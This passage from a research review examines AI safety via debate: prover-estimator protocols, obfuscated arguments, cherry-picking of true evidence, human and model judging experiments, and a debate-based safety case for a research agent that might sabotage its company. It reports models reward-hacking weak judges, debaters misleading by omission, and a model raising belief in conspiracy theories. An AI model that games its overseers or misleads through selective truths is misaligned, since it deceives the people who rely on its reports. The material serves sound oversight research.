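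Li and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible if debaters can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them. With a constant of 4 at each of three levels, a protocol needs at least 58 judgements to be right 95 percent of the time under any pattern of judgements. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on a large argument only if it fails when many of its steps are wrong. Li and colleagues make that condition exact and show that new debate rules won't remove it unless they use more than the answers people give.

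### Barnes's objections

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from her 2020 article. In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, since a judge can reject bad arguments by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

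Barnes pointed out that arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step, don't qualify as stable. Some knowledge may have no stable argument to support it. For example, a system that learned a language only by reading texts in it might translate well without being able to give a short, robust case for any given translation.

Irving agreed with her. He said he and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more debates with human participants, because experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted such experiments to aim for very high reliability, not just a statistically significant improvement.

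Jacob Pfau, also at the institute, thought the result should change more minds than Barnes thought it should, but agreed that researchers need to find out how often stable arguments exist. He suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is correct but isn't the one in the book. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

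### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. Their main experiment used two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models judged the final claims, and the estimator learned from their verdicts on the subclaims.

The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim and the estimates stayed close to 50 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

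Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn by trial and error, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models couldn't yet split claims sensibly. The experiment also used shallow debates and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Other recent work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), tests ordinary debate instead of prover-estimator debate.

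### When the prover chooses the studies

All these guarantees assume that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim. A prover who selects evidence can violate this assumption without giving any wrong answers.

Suppose there are 100 sound studies of the drug and, as in the caffeine example, 40 found a benefit and 60 didn't. The question is whether most of them found a benefit. Alice lists the 40 favourable studies and 20 of the others, describes each one truthfully, and applies the majority rule to her list. Two thirds of the listed studies are favourable, so the argument has a stability constant of 4.

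Bob knows all 100 studies. If he honestly gives the claim a probability of 0 and then gives honest probabilities for the listed studies, his figures contradict each other, because the listed studies imply a yes. With the same stakes as before, his options are:

| What Bob does | What Alice earns |
|---|---|
| Rejects the claim and is honest about the listed studies | 0.25 |
| Rejects the claim and doubts the favourable studies enough to be consistent | 0.25 |
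| Accepts the false claim | 0.0625 |

Bob does best by accepting the false claim, so training him to win would teach him to endorse it. The random checks don't help, because every study he picks matches Alice's description.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, since Alice's list doesn't settle the question. Li and colleagues require that a human can easily confirm that the answers to the subclaims would settle the claim, and they let the rule reject any split that is too hard to verify. A judge who knew about the missing studies would reject Alice's list, but one who relies on the debaters to find studies may not know that any are missing.

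The protocol could require Alice to add a subclaim that the studies she left out wouldn't change the result. This raises the stability constant only from 4 to 5 and turns her omission into a false statement that Bob can give a low probability. But someone still has to judge that subclaim, which may be as hard as answering the original question. Bob can't help by naming a missing study, because he only gives probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the original debate proposal.

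Fixing the list in advance works better. In the caffeine plan, the researcher decides which trials count, so leaving out a qualifying trial is an error in carrying out the plan that Bob can point to. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also considers a researcher who asks only whether caffeine improves learning and leaves the AI system to write and justify the plan. Alice could then look at the results first and choose a minimum trial length that excludes the unfavourable trials. Each step of her plan might look reasonable to a human who hadn't seen the alternatives.

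With a fixed list, random checks can be very effective against selection. In the earlier sum over the first 10,000 whole numbers, 5,047 of the values are −1. Suppose Alice claims that the −1s are in the majority and has to give a value for every number. If her conclusion were false, at least 47 of her 5,047 −1s would be wrong, and checking 320 of those −1s at random would find an error about 95 percent of the time. By contrast, a neutral party had to calculate about 9,800 values to limit a debater's influence on the heuristic estimate to 100. Fewer checks are enough here because Alice has committed to a value for every term, so she can no longer mislead by leaving terms out.

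Few real questions come with such a list. Li and colleagues begin with the example of an AI agent doing social science. The agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then report the most surprising one. Their protocol could catch this if the agent had to defend a claim about how many statistics it had calculated. If it only had to defend the reported statistic, every subclaim could be true even though the agent had cherry-picked it.

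Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a majority vote can make arguments stable if each human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it. But the protocol doesn't check independence, so Alice could choose ten studies that all used the same faulty measurement, and the vote would look far more robust than it is. They warn that safety then depends on establishing independence by other means. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could do this even for three pieces of evidence.

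Another commenter on their post, Charlie Steiner, argued that Bob faces a similar trap when people have predictable biases. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can word them to make human judgements inconsistent. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting himself. Irving called this a big issue and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error. He also told a third commenter that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because he is a similar model that can see her reasoning. But in the drug example, Bob knows about every study and still does best by agreeing with her.

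### The debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that debate training could make the agent honest, that continued training could keep it honest, and that a few remaining errors wouldn't be disastrous. They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument.

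Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that considers every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human to judge each path. Their case requires that debate give nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers be true. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first condition, and Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate will deal with them. The second condition includes stability, meaning that small changes wouldn't matter, because debate only approximates the full process. They weren't sure how to show this, so they left the space for evidence blank.

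They also worry that a prover could define the same term differently in different subclaims, as the debaters did with "the iceberg" in the 2019 experiments. Cross-examination discourages this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. They hope a future protocol can combine the two.

Buhl and colleagues discuss the selective use of true claims mainly in a footnote and among the possible objections. Before anyone uses one of the agent's papers, a checking system would debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They note that this might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat, but each action might look harmless even if the actions together did damage. They would also reset the agent's data centre after each task. This makes it harder for the agent to mislead researchers gradually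 over a series of papers, but it doesn't prevent the agent from leaving something out of a single paper.

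## Debates over a hidden text: choosing which quotations to show

The nearest practical test of adversarial selection comes from debates about short stories. Two debaters who have read a story argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hasn't read it. They can quote the story to the judge, and software confirms that each quotation is genuine, but the judge doesn't know what the rest of the story contains.

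### Judging a story from quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess an answer from general knowledge. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so together they could reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story per round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

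For comparison, some judges heard a single advocate, who had twice as much space and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates and 74 percent of the 96 sessions with a single advocate. Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge who could read the story would be right about 92.5 percent of the time. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen 3.5 percent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 percent with a single advocate.

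Judges also had to state how confident they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is 95 percent sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, while one who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with a single advocate, so judges who heard a single advocate would have done better, on average, by saying 50 percent and stopping at once.

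Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. GPT-4 Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both experiments.

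| Debaters | Judges | No help | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The 2023 version of GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

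*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with a single advocate or no help, except for the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than alone. Judges who could read the article did best of all. In the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore seems to come from passing hidden information to the judge.

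An opponent did help when a model could choose which answer to defend and chose the wrong one. Judges were much more likely to notice the error if a second model argued against it.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

In both story experiments, the researchers analyzed every wrong verdict. When there was only one advocate, missing quotations were the main cause. In 13 of the 25 sessions that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest advocate. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74 percent of their cases. The advocate quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that refuted it, even when the judge asked for them.

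As Khan and colleagues point out, the judge can hardly tell an advocate who has nothing to hide from one who is hiding something. So treating an advocate's silence as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do, doesn't work well here.

A second debater can quote the hidden passage but doesn't always do so. In 11 of the 24 debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. Khan and colleagues blame the honest debater's choice of quotations in 67 percent of the debates it lost in their study. Often the honest debater didn't use a passage in the story that clearly established the right answer or refuted the opponent. These failures contributed to the honest debater's loss in about 7 percent of all debates in the first experiment and 8 percent in the second.

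Some debates had no such passage. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26 percent of the lost debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 percent it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. (A lost debate could have several causes.) Judges also overlooked evidence they had been shown, in 38 percent of the lost debates in the first experiment and 25 percent in the second.

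Still, choosing quotations seems to have done less damage than commenting on them. GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate when it judged debates made up only of quotations than when it also read the debaters' arguments, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. Few passages in a short story probably support a wrong answer without explanation, so a dishonest debater who can only quote has little to choose from.

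### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the most convincing one. In a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, those arguing for the correct answer had an advantage that grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were strong than when both were weak, but with a single advocate, more persuasion made judges less accurate.

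Michael and colleagues found the same pattern when human debaters replaced GPT-4, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly, and that picking the most persuasive of four arguments made no clear difference.

These results may make the honest side look stronger than it is, because developers train models to be honest and many models are bad at arguing for something false. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. People were much better at arguing for the wrong answer, and deceived the judge in 40 percent of their dishonest sessions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025)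 reports that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. A model that had learned to deceive might be better at arguing for positions it did not believe.

Training is a harder test than picking the best of several arguments, because the debaters can learn what works on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent.

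In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each criticism to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from saying enough.

### Debates without a hidden text

More recent experiments have tested debate on questions where the debaters know more than the judge but have no private document to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges were meant to start with a false belief about the topic.

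Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while accuracy with a single advocate was about 50 percent. Even 58 percent isn't much better than tossing a coin. Results for model judges were mixed. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, and a single advocate lowered it by 1.3 percent.

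*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge sees both the task and the proposed answer. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of only summarising them. In tasks like these, one fact that a debater left out can settle the question. A program is wrong if the critic shows one input on which it fails, however many successful inputs its defender lists.

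### Attempts to mislead the judge

No debater in these debates was instructed to mislead by careful selection. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In that study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story.

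Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit weaknesses in human judgement, using jargon, fallacies, greater length, or reliance on what the judge had heard first. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

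The experiment mostly measures style. Each debater opened with facts chosen to favour its side, but these openings stayed the same when the later arguments changed. Measuring selection would require keeping the style the same and changing only which facts each debater presents. The rules also barred new evidence from the final speeches, so a debater who noticed an omission late in the debate couldn't correct it.

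Experiments on persuasion without an opponent deal with selection more directly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the conspiracy-theory experiment mentioned alongside the physics debates. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model argued for the theory under its normal settings, belief rose by 11.9 points. When it also had instructions to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

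That smaller average combines two outcomes. In 15 percent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory, and belief fell by about 14 points. In the others, belief rose by nearly 8 points. About 6 percent of the model's relevant claims were false despite the accuracy rule. But belief rose by 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations, so the falsehoods probably don't explain the effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context.

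They also found that after the version without the accuracy rule, belief fell below its starting point when a model in a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well a correction would work if every claim in the first conversation had been true.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that language models, too, often accepted unsupported rumours after reading only truthful fragments. A judge model reviewing the same evidence often accepted the rumours as well.

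### Can an opponent supply what is missing?

Supporters of debate can reply that an opponent only needs to find the decisive omission, and the story experiments support this. Hidden passages caused most of the wrong verdicts when judges heard a single advocate, and judges did better when an opponent could quote those passages.

Longer debates generally don't help model judges, though they might be expected to if debaters mainly help by correcting each other's omissions. In Khan and colleagues' tests, extra rounds didn't help GPT-4 Turbo and made weaker judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the programming and logic debates. This may be because debaters already present their best evidence in the first round. Human judges may benefit more from a reply, since a quarter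 of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong had ended after one round.

Repeating the debate with other judges may be more useful than prolonging it. When Khan and colleagues combined six people's verdicts on the same question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose to as much as 98 percent. They don't know whether combining verdicts averages out mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters, who might leave out a key passage in one debate but not in another.

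The choice of questions also favours the reply. Both story experiments used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This excludes most questions like the caffeine one, where many small pieces of evidence point both ways.

Suppose 80 passages in a story bear on a question and none is decisive. If each is 100 characters long, showing them all under Michael and colleagues' limits would take at least 16 rounds, but their debates averaged 2.7, so the judge would do better to read the story. A question about published research might have 10,000 relevant passages, which would take 2,000 rounds to show, and reading everything may be impractical too. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for such questions.

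Accuracy figures also miss selection by a debater who is defending the right answer, as in Holland and colleagues' example of the unsafe bridge.

Even when an opponent supplies the missing evidence, the judge still has to give it proper weight. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models factual claims along with evidence on both sides. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four models chose one side 21 to 48 percent of the time, although their instructions described the "conflicting" option in detail and told them not to pick a side when the evidence conflicted.

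Some of these answers may be reasonable. For example, one claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with 96 percent average confidence, and many people would probably agree. Xu also hasn't independently confirmed the dataset's labels. But when Xu asked two of the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. A judge could ask that question separately before choosing a winner, though this only helps once someone has presented the evidence on both sides.
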